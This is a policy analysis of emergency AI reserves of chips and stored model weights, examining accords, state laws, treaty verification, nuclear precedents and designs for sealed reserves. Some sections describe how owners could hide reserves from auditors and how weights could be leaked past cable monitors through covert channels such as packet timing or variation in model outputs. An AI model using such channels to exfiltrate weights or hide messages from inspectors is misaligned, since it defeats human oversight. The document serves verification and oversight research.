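On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

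Whether the auditor would see a stored model depends on what the company counts as a control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, in which companies promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and the auditor assesses whether the monitoring and controls work as intended. A stored model has finished training and is not deployed. A thorough auditor might notice from the training records that a model had been built and never released, and ask what happened to it. But the accord does not require the company to show the auditor every copy of its weights.

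The accord also largely lets companies choose who audits them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. An owner who wanted to hide a reserve could choose an auditor with a narrow brief. If the auditor found the reserve anyway, the report would go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the government or the public.

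A separate presidential order from June set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, these reviews take place before a model's public release, so a developer would have no reason to submit a model it never intends to release.

### How an owner could break the law

A company that left its reserve switched off and said nothing about it could probably stay within these rules until the Illinois audits begin. Making public statements about the model would be riskier, because all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that announced it had deleted a dangerous model but secretly kept a copy would very likely break that rule. However, an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith might protect a company whose executives didn't know about the copy.

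A company could also break the law by ignoring its own framework. If it promised there to keep all unreleased weights on closely monitored systems, storing some on an unmonitored drive in a safe would be a violation, even though no state requires that particular promise. A company planning a reserve therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague.

The penalties are small compared with the cost of a reserve. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.4% of the roughly $250 million that 10,000 H100-equivalents cost in the smuggling case described earlier. New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Bad publicity might worry a large developer more than these fines, but only if the reserve were discovered.

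The state laws also give owners a reason not to test a reserve. An owner who regularly tests one and assesses its dangers may have to send the state a summary of the results. Locking the model away untested is more dangerous, but it leaves the owner with nothing to send.

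## What would an undeclared reserve do to an international agreement?

An undeclared reserve of 10,000 chips would violate almost any agreement that limits AI by counting chips, even if its owner never switched it on, because a state that declares its chips also promises that it has no others. A reserve consisting only of model weights on an encrypted drive might not break any rule, because most proposals count chips, not files.

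### What states have agreed so far

No binding international limit on frontier AI was in force in late November 2026, so a hidden reserve could not yet have violated one. The United States and China had agreed mostly to hold talks. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release.

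After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of this, as publicly described, requires either country to declare its chips. At the summit, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

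A hidden reserve could still damage the incident channel. Suppose custodians in the United States switched on a reserve to hunt an escaped AI, and the reserve broke into Chinese computers. A Chinese official would ask over the channel whether the intruder was American. If the custodians had hidden the reserve from their own government, the American official would honestly deny knowing anything. Once investigators traced the attack, the denial would look like a lie, and Beijing would have less reason to believe the next message.

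The United Nations has not got beyond talks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that its secretary-general, António Guterres, called at a summit in Barbados for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. Most countries wanted to work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

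Researchers have drafted stricter agreements than governments have been willing to discuss. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. The agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A reserve of 10,000 chips would be 625 times that limit, but the two-server reserve described earlier would be legal because it has only 16.

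### Checking declared chips and finding the rest

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. The first is to check that a state's declared uses of chips are reported accurately and allowed by the rules. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, which requires inspectors to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has hidden large numbers of chips that "can be used for violations". An idle reserve can be used for violations, so inspectors who missed one would fail at the second task even if its chips had never run.

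Monitoring declared chips well does not make up for being bad at finding hidden data centres, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of attempts to misuse declared chips but only 20% of hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, so inspectors would catch about 20% of violations, even if they raised the detection rate for declared chips to 99%.

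Much of the technical research concerns chips that inspectors can already reach. Proposed methods include security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even if states could rely on the hardware, a sensor attached to a declared chip would give inspectors no information about an undeclared chip in a warehouse. Inspectors could return to check that nobody had moved known chips to a secret site, but they could not do this for chips they had never known about.

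The RAND paper's other methods are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These methods work for hidden chips as well as declared ones, and they need no new technology, so states could use them soon. But their effectiveness is unclear, according to the paper, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A frozen reserve needs few people, and they may believe they are protecting the world.

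Nuclear inspectors have also found it easier to check declared sites than to find undeclared ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate suspicious sites, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging, but hidden chips may be harder to detect because they don't emit radiation as uranium and plutonium do.

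A company's undeclared reserve could also implicate its government. The RAND paper suggests expecting governments to notice violations on their own territory before foreign inspectors do, and treating a failure to report them as a possible sign of complicity. This would discourage governments from ignoring violations, but it could also lead to sanctions against a government that didn't know about the reserve.

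### How fast a reserve could break a cap

Many proposals limit the number of operations that a developer may use to train a model. The time a hidden reserve needs to reach such a cap is

cap / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds,

with the same speed per chip as in the earlier GPT-4 calculation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a cap of 10^25, and Miotti and colleagues one of 10^27. The last column of the table shows how many hidden chips would be enough to reach each cap in a year.

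| Cap, in operations | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours | 80 |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days | 800 |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 290 days | 80,000 |

A year is a useful yardstick because the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least that far from having enough material for a bomb. To get the same warning under the strictest cap, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had hidden 80 chips, or ten servers. Even when nobody is hiding chips, outsiders can reliably find only collections of roughly 10,000 or more. The 10^27 cap is the only one of the three under which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a reserve large enough to cut the warning below a year, and it would permit training runs 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

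Slightly exceeding a strict cap of 10^24 operations would violate the agreement but would not be very dangerous in itself. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A state with a reserve of 10,000 chips could repeat that run in 12 days, but it would gain nothing new. It would need to keep cheating for longer to build something better than existing models.

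The owner of a reserve could gain more, though, by spending three days improving the frontier model already stored there. The strict cap also protects less over time, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. The draft agreement therefore restricts research too.

In other respects, the table exaggerates the danger. It assumes that all the chips are in one place, connected to each other and running without a break. An owner who had split the reserve among ten buildings to hide it would train more slowly, and every owner would need data and people who know how to train large models. Because of these obstacles, training might take a few weeks instead of three days, but it would not take a year.

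Inspectors would need to find a forbidden run quickly, because a late discovery may be useless. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if they detect the run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to be a warning. Under a 10^24 cap, inspectors would have only days to notice that a reserve had started up, get permission to enter and stop the run.

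### The argument over three inspections or seven

No inspection system removes all doubt, so states have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. It had first asked for 20 inspections a year and then came down to seven, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have reassured each side but also given the other a chance to spy.

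Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how to carry out inspections, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal because those were the tests that needed inspections.

An inspection quota would be even less effective against hidden chips than against underground explosions. An explosion shakes the ground, so inspectors know when and roughly where to look, but a sealed reserve gives no such signal. In the earlier example, a satellite search of a country with five million commercial buildings produced 5,000 false alarms. Checking them all at seven inspections a year would take more than 700 years. A tip from someone who had worked at the site would be far more useful.

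Daley mainly worries that attempts to reduce doubt about compliance can make it worse. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. Its rivals then become less sure that it is complying and ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI strengthens both sides of this cycle, because software that picks out a forbidden training run from power records could also reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could expand its computing.

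Hidden reserves would give opponents of an agreement a convenient argument, because nobody can prove that a rival has none. Critics of the nuclear test ban similarly argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be, and critics chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with the rough estimate that a state might conceal up to 100,000 chips.

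Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists ran such tests for detecting nuclear explosions over two decades, and states later used its ideas in the 1996 comprehensive test ban, which is still not in force. In a simple test for reserves, one country could hide a known number of switched-off chips and another could try to find them. The result would replace some of the guesswork, although a country that was good at hiding chips might prefer not to reveal it.

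### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

South Africa is a rare case in which inspectors investigated whether a former nuclear power had declared everything. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Later that year it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. It did not disclose the bombs until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built and dismantled them.

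To check whether anything was missing from the list, inspectors used old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country's enrichment plant had produced. Weighing the listed material could not reveal what had been left off. The uranium that enters such a plant has to come out as either product or waste, so a large gap between the estimate and the list would suggest a hidden stock. The first calculations showed a discrepancy, but after a long examination of the plant's records and waste, the inspectors concluded that the list was consistent with what the plant could have made.

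South Africa also let inspectors visit sites that were not on its list and talk to people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors found no sign of a hidden stock. Other governments accepted this finding, although it did not prove that no hidden stock existed.

Inspectors could apply the same method to chips. The number a country has bought, minus those it has sold or scrapped, should equal the number it declares. Chips are in one way easier to track than uranium, since manufacturers can give each one a serial number. But if a country had bought a million chips and could not document what had happened to 1% of them, the gap would be 10,000 chips, enough for a whole reserve. The method would not work for model weights, because copying them uses up nothing that inspectors could measure.

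South Africa's cooperation may have mattered more than the method. It had given up its bombs and wanted the world to believe it, so it had strong reason to open its records. The owner of an undeclared AI reserve would want to hide or destroy such records. The case therefore shows that inspectors can reach a convincing conclusion about a country with nothing left to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for one that is still hiding something.

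### Suspicion and discovery

States may hide reserves because they suspect each other, even if neither has any evidence. Let *q* be the chance, in one government's judgement, that its rival has a hidden reserve. Let *L* be its loss if the rival uses that reserve and it has none of its own, and let *K* be the cost of keeping one, including the risk of discovery. Hiding a reserve is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *K*.

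If *L* is 20 times *K*, the government should hide a reserve as soon as it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its rival has one. The rival can make the same calculation, and each government has a reason to raise its estimate of *q* because it knows the other is making it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the general point that weak verification tempts states to cheat before others do.

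Better inspections could slow this process by lowering *q*, because a rival's reserve would be less likely to go unnoticed, and by raising *K*, because the government's own reserve would be more likely to be found. Penalties raise *K* further. An agreement could therefore survive some suspicion if its members thought that inspectors would probably find a reserve and that discovery would do its owner serious harm.

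A discovery would also cast doubt on everything else the owner had declared. Suppose inspectors usually find one hidden site in five. If they find one, a rival might reasonably suspect that there are four more. The owner could open the site and show that its chips had never trained a model, but that would not show whether the other four existed. Iran faced this problem after it declared Fordow, when inspectors asked what else it had left out.

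But a violation need not destroy an agreement. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and promised to dismantle it. The treaty survived, but the dispute lasted for years, and the United States had said it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone.

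States could limit the damage by agreeing in advance how to respond. The RAND paper suggests a series of steps for ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Stronger measures include more intrusive checks, a temporary pause at some data centres and partial penalties. A government that found 1,000 undeclared chips in a company's warehouse would then have an alternative to ignoring them or leaving the agreement. The steps would be harder to follow if it found 100,000 chips on a military base, because the owner could finish a training run before answering the request for clarification.

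### A reserve that nobody can destroy

A hidden reserve might also make an agreement easier to reach. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, both already had nuclear missiles on submarines that could survive a surprise attack. A government with a safe AI reserve might similarly accept a stricter cap on training, because a rival that cheated could not leave it helpless. It could also take time to investigate a suspicious report before reacting.

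The submarine precedent is the best argument for tolerating reserves under an agreement, but the submarines were not undeclared. The 1972 agreement limited the number of missile submarines and submarine launchers each side could have. Each side used satellites to count the other's submarines during construction and in port, and both promised not to obstruct the counting through deliberate concealment. They kept only the submarines' positions at sea secret. The precedent therefore supports a reserve with a known size and a hidden location.

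A reserve that rivals know nothing about also cannot deter them from attacking. It would reassure only its owner, and only while it stayed secret. A government planning to sabotage its rival's data centres would go ahead, believing that nothing would be left. The reserve might help the victim recover, but it would not have prevented the attack.

The comparison with submarines has another weakness. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable and roughly equal. An AI agreement may lack that basis if the leading side expects a lasting monopoly. A reserve could also give its owner false confidence once the model in it was out of date.

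### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that stability comes from leaving AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, whereas the argument for reserves is that it comes from keeping them safe from attack. The paper's standoff, called mutually assured AI malfunction, works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and sabotage it, by hacking or by striking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend making data centres more transparent to other states and placing them far from cities.

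A hidden reserve would weaken the threat of sabotage, because a rival cannot threaten a site it doesn't know about, and sabotage does less harm to a state with spare chips elsewhere. A rival that suspected a reserve might attack earlier, before the reserve was ready, or attack more sites in the hope of hitting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes disrupting forbidden projects among its means of enforcement, so a reserve that was safe from sabotage would be safe from that disruption too.

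The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide chips, so this form of deterrence tends to undermine the transparency it needs. However, states have sometimes accepted the danger of revealing targets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They could accept this risk partly because they kept submarines at sea, which is another argument for allowing some kind of protected reserve.

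The larger a reserve is, the more it weakens this form of deterrence. A state with a million chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days. If saboteurs destroyed everything except a reserve of 10,000 chips, the same run would take eight years. The threat of sabotage would still deter the owner almost as much as before, and the owner would have enough chips left to run a capable model in an emergency. With a reserve of 100,000 chips, the run would take 290 days, and an owner determined to dominate might accept that delay and risk sabotage. A rival that does not know how large the reserve is has to plan for the larger one.

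## Can a reserve be declared and still do its job?

An owner can declare a reserve without telling everyone where it is, which would avoid much of the harm of full secrecy. But inspectors have to learn something about the reserve, and whatever they learn may reach the adversary it is meant to survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every state to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors need such a register to check for missing chips, but a saboteur or an escaped AI could use it as a list of targets.

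Harack, Trager and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*. It is less severe for a reserve than for a working laboratory, because different people need different facts. A rival government mainly wants to know how many chips there are and whether they are training anything. A regulator also needs to know who can open the reserve, while an attacker needs to know where it is. A sensible design therefore discloses the reserve's size and activity but keeps its location confidential, though somebody usually has to visit a site to confirm what it contains.

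### Five designs

The table compares five ways of handling the conflict. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Fully secret | Declared, location secret | Sealed under inspection | Held jointly by several states | No reserve, dangerous weights destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Hard to find, but no outsider checks the security | Hard to find, and overseers can set standards | Easy to find, well guarded, more insiders | Easy to find, guards from several states, most insiders | No extra copy to steal |
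| Unauthorised use | No outsider can refuse or notice | Overseers know whom to hold responsible | Breaking a seal sets off an alarm | Several governments have to agree | None |
| Premature use | Custodians judge the alarm alone | Overseers can question the alarm | Others have a little time to object | Least likely, but help may come too late | None |
| Value as cover for development | High | Moderate, lower if inspectors can visit | Low while the seals hold | Low | None |
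| Effect on agreements | Breaks most limits on chips | Compatible if the chips count towards a limit | Compatible | Could build trust | A simple rule, but nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Survival in an emergency | Good until someone reveals it | Good if overseers keep the secret | Weak against sabotage | Weak against sabotage or a veto | Nothing to use |

Full secrecy beats the other options only on survival, and one informer can end that advantage. Destroying the weights removes a reserve's dangers along with its benefits, and people already disagree about whether that is wise. The three designs in between depend on inspectors being able to check a reserve without exposing it.

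### Sealing the chips

Inspectors could start without any new technology. They would count the chips and record their serial numbers. The owner would cut the power, and the inspectors would put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets and main switches, cameras at the doors and a meter on the supply line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors with access to data centres could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, and the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place around the world.

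The draft agreement on superintelligence would make such storage compulsory for some chips. If inspectors could not confirm that a data centre was following the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would continually check that they stayed off. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also lists storage facilities among the places where a state could lawfully keep its chips, as long as it reported them. A sealed reserve would therefore fit existing proposals without a special exemption.

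A seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet but doesn't stop them from opening it. Ten thousand chips could exceed the strictest proposed training cap in three days, so a monthly visit would be too late, and the power meter and cameras would have to report continuously. A single eight-chip server draws about 8 kilowatts, which would be obvious on a power line that should carry nothing.

An attacker might follow the reporting line to the reserve or send commands back along it. An optical fibre with only a transmitter at the reserve would stop the commands but not hide the site. Another option is resident inspectors, like the two that the US nuclear regulator stations at every commercial nuclear power plant. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors in a sealed facility could report each judgement as a yes or no, perhaps with a flag visible from far outside.

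The owner could also make the chips less useful for training. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. A reserve needs fast connections only within each group of 16 chips that runs a copy of the model, so slow cables could join the groups to each other. The owner of a 10,000-chip reserve, which has 625 such groups, would then have to rewire the building in view of the cameras to train a frontier model efficiently.

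The protection from slow cables may not last, because the draft agreement bases it on the training methods of 2025. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warns that a cheater could train over much slower links with a moderate loss of efficiency. Slow cables would also not stop the stored model from designing its successor once someone had switched it on.

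### Watching the cables

A sealed reserve needs no network connection, but its owner may want one for tests or in an emergency. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check what passes through such a connection. The method relies on cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that an owner could also use to check stored weights. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

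A device on every cable into the building would hash the data going in and out and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner would store the data. Later the inspectors could pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The owner would send that data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner had altered the data, the hashes would not match. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a chip the other had made.

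Someone could still hide a message in permitted traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers. To prevent this, the device would overwrite the unused parts and release packets on a fixed schedule. A model's answers are harder to clean, because the same model can answer the same question slightly differently each time, and a cheat could hide a message in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even after checks. In their worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days.

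A reserve would leak less because it is smaller. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips could leak

10,000 × 2,000 tokens × 0.1 bits = 2 million bits per second,

so smuggling out the model would take about 46 days. A one-day test could leak about 2% of it. Owners therefore have a good reason to keep tests short, and inspectors have a good reason to insist on it.

The device detects data leaving through the cables, but not forbidden work inside the building. Nobody has built one, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration within months. The owner could also bypass the cables with a hidden transmitter that used the air, the pipes or the power lines. MIRI's survey suggests that shielding, jamming and surprise inspections could hold such leaks to a few thousand bits per second for less than 1% of the cost of the chips. At 5,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte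 model would take about 50 years to leak. The survey took three weeks, and its conclusions are tentative.

Inspectors would also need a way to deal with errors. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a similar scheme, points out that a mismatched hash could result from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would let cheats blame malfunctions. The draft recommends testing the equipment for typical false alarms and agreeing beforehand on how to investigate any other mismatches.

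### A declaration that stays sealed

Hashes can also protect the declaration itself. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a method for North Korea, which might refuse to list its nuclear sites for fear of giving the United States a list of targets. They divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart. For each point, the government writes a record describing the site there or stating that there is none. It adds a random number to each record and hashes the result.

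The government then pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left, which it publishes. To open one record later, it reveals the record, its random number and the 18 other hashes that link it to the published one. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the record was part of the original declaration, without seeing the other records. Without the random numbers, an attacker could hash every likely record on a laptop and see which ones matched.

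Declaring only a hash of the reserve's records would solve much of the problem with a regulator's register. The regulator's computers would hold the hash, and the owner could keep the records on paper in a safe. An AI that read everything on the regulator's network would learn that a reserve had been declared, but not where it was. The owner could also publish a new hash after each refresh. If each declaration included the hash of the one before, the owner could not rewrite the reserve's history.

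The published hash proves that the owner wrote the declaration by a certain date and has not changed it since. It doesn't prove that the declaration is true, so inspectors still have to visit sites as the owner reveals them. It also doesn't prove that the declaration is complete. An owner could write "no site here" for a location where a warehouse held 10,000 chips, and the hash would still match the declaration.

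The method does make an omission harder to explain away. If inspectors learned of the warehouse from a satellite or an informer, they could name the grid point and demand the record. The owner would then have to produce either a valid declaration or a written lie. Philippe and colleagues expect the risk of being caught to encourage complete declarations, but that works only if inspectors have a fair chance of finding the warehouse some other way. They may not have that chance if the reserve is fewer than 10,000 chips, and they almost certainly don't if it is weights on a drive.

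Challenges would need a limit, since a rival that could challenge every point would soon learn every reserve's location. With ten challenges a year, a rival guessing at random would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance each year of finding a single reserve. A rival with good intelligence would do much better. After a correct challenge, the owner of an honestly declared reserve would have to assume that its location was no longer secret, and move it.

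### Known numbers, hidden places

An owner could instead publish a list of possible sites and keep secret which ones hold chips. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes such a scheme for nuclear missiles. A state with 300 missile silos promises to keep at least 200 empty. It publishes the locations of all 300 and a separate hash for each empty one. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, selects one of the hashes. The state reveals which silo that hash refers to and opens the silo's door so that commercial satellites can see inside. After ten years, the checks would have revealed only 20 empty silos.

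Suppose an owner of AI chips lists 30 buildings and declares that ten of them hold 1,000 chips each. If the owner had secretly filled five of the 20 supposedly empty buildings, inspecting four of those 20 at random over two years would have about a 70% chance of exposing at least one. An honest owner would have revealed four empty buildings by then, leaving an attacker with 26 to consider. The owner could restore the uncertainty by moving the chips occasionally.

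The scheme works less well for chips than for missiles. Satellites can photograph the inside of an open silo but not of a server hall, so somebody would have to go inside. Patton and Podvig would choose the silo a day ahead, because removing a missile takes many hours and is hard to hide. A few lorries could take away 125 servers overnight, so inspectors would have to be nearby when the site was drawn. Convincing decoys would also need cooling equipment and guards. Spreading the reserve across 30 buildings would give little protection against a country with missiles, though more against an AI that had to bribe or deceive someone at each.

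Patton and Podvig designed their scheme so that a state could use it alone, without a treaty or a partner. This suits AI, since no treaty requires any country to admit inspectors to its data centres. A company could also invite an independent team to inspect its own. But a voluntary scheme covers only the sites that the state or company chooses to list.

### Missile submarines

Later arms treaties kept the principle of the 1972 agreement, which limited the number of missile submarines but let their positions at sea stay secret. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia reported their deployed warheads and launchers twice a year. Inspectors at submarine bases could choose a missile and count its warheads.

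The comparison between a submarine and an AI reserve fails in part because a submarine moves. A spy's report of its position is out of date within hours, but a data centre's address stays useful until the owner moves the chips. The nearest equivalent to a submarine would be servers in shipping containers. A container of 100 chips could run six copies of a trillion-weight model, but it would need 100 kilowatts of power wherever it stopped.

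Submarines are also easier to count than chips, because they have to return to port. Chips leave the factory in boxes and can stay in good storage indefinitely.

Even this well-tested arrangement depended on politics. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and both countries stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections. They promised to respect the limits anyway, but Patton and Podvig note that this promise was hard to verify. Rivals who accept a reserve because inspectors can count its chips could similarly become suspicious of it if the inspections stop.

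### The smallpox laboratories

The smallpox stocks resemble a sealed reserve in a known location. Two authorised laboratories hold them, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at the Vector institute near Novosibirsk. The World Health Organization inspects the safety of both every two years, and a committee of scientists reviews proposals for research with the virus. In more than 40 years, neither authorised stock is known to have caused an outbreak.

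The arrangement did not stop one of its custodians from cheating. During the 1980s the Soviet Union was an official keeper of the smallpox virus and, according to Ken Alibek, was also producing it by the tonne as a weapon. Safety inspections of the declared freezers could not have revealed this. The owner of a small, well-run AI reserve might likewise point to it as proof of good behaviour while developing a stronger model elsewhere.

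Smallpox also shows that end dates can slip. Governments set a deadline of June 1999 for destroying the virus, moved it to 2002, and then dropped the fixed date to allow more research. Meanwhile, destroying the stocks became less useful. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian scientists had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. A frontier model could stop being rare much sooner, since a free model may match it within a year.

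The two laboratories can leave most of their virus samples frozen for decades. But a reserve that had to match a current AI would need a new model every few months, and inspectors would have to check each one.

### Joint custody and the fuel bank

The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel that any member state may be able to draw on. The reserve is stored at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to run a large reactor for three years. Governments and a private foundation gave $150 million to set it up. The IAEA received the uranium in late 2019, and no country is known to have used any of it.

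The rules for using the bank are clear and public. A country can buy fuel from it if a disruption has cut off the country's supply, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, and inspectors have no unresolved concerns about its nuclear material. Outsiders can check most of these conditions, and no single customer or donor decides alone. The bank reassures countries that they don't need their own enrichment plants, and a joint AI reserve might similarly make national reserves seem less necessary.

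Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. They describe a data centre on neutral ground where both sides would monitor the equipment, staff and physical security. They think states could not yet verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and might still be unable to after five years of serious work. A joint reserve would need both kinds of agreement. Its members could probably confirm that the chips were idle, but might struggle to agree that an emergency had begun.

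Foreign staff would also learn the site's secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that engineers can wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. Possible precautions include barring inspectors from jobs at AI companies for some years afterwards. The most extreme precaution is to make them live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

The fuel bank is a poor model in other ways. Its uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb, and a reactor uses it up. Stolen or borrowed weights can do harm immediately, and the borrower can keep a copy forever. A joint reserve should therefore keep the weights itself and let members send it tasks. The fuel bank can also respond slowly, because a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, while an escaped AI might spread within hours.

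Joint custody also protects against fewer dangers. If the United States and China shared a reserve, either could refuse to open it, so neither could rely on it against the other. It would be useful against an escaped AI that both feared, if enough custodians could still reach each other to combine their parts of the key.

### What to ask of a proposed reserve

Anyone approving a reserve should first check that the proposal names the emergency and the task, such as reading logs from an infected network or replacing data centres after sabotage. Reading logs takes a few servers, while replacing data centres takes thousands of chips, so an owner who claims both purposes should have to justify each separately.

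The assessor can then ask for the smallest reserve that would do the job. A reserve of 160 chips could run ten copies of a trillion-weight model and handle perhaps 1,000 tasks at once. Training with it would take about six months to reach a cap of 10^24 operations, while 10,000 chips would take three days. The owner should explain how the extra chips would help enough in an emergency to justify losing so much warning time.

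The overseers should include people who don't work for the owner and whose careers don't depend on the owner's approval. The assessor needs to know whether the overseers can visit without notice, refuse a request to open the reserve, and report misuse to someone with the power to stop it. If only the owner's staff know the location, the overseers have to rely on the owner's word. A reasonable compromise would be to give the location to two or three inspectors who keep nothing on a networked computer.

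The conditions for use should refer to events that people outside the reserve can confirm, as the fuel bank's do. A condition such as "a serious threat from AI" would allow almost anything. A better rule might require evidence from two independent organisations that an AI system is spreading and that its developer cannot stop it. The plan should also state which tasks the model may do at each stage, how many custodians must agree, and whom they will warn before the model accesses anyone else's computers.

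A refresh rule should set how often new models arrive, who tests them and whether anyone may train them on site. The simplest option is to ban on-site training. Inspectors could then compare each stored model's fingerprint with that of the version its developer delivered, and treat any difference as a violation. If the owner wants to adapt models for the reserve, it should do so at a declared laboratory under the same rules as other AI development.

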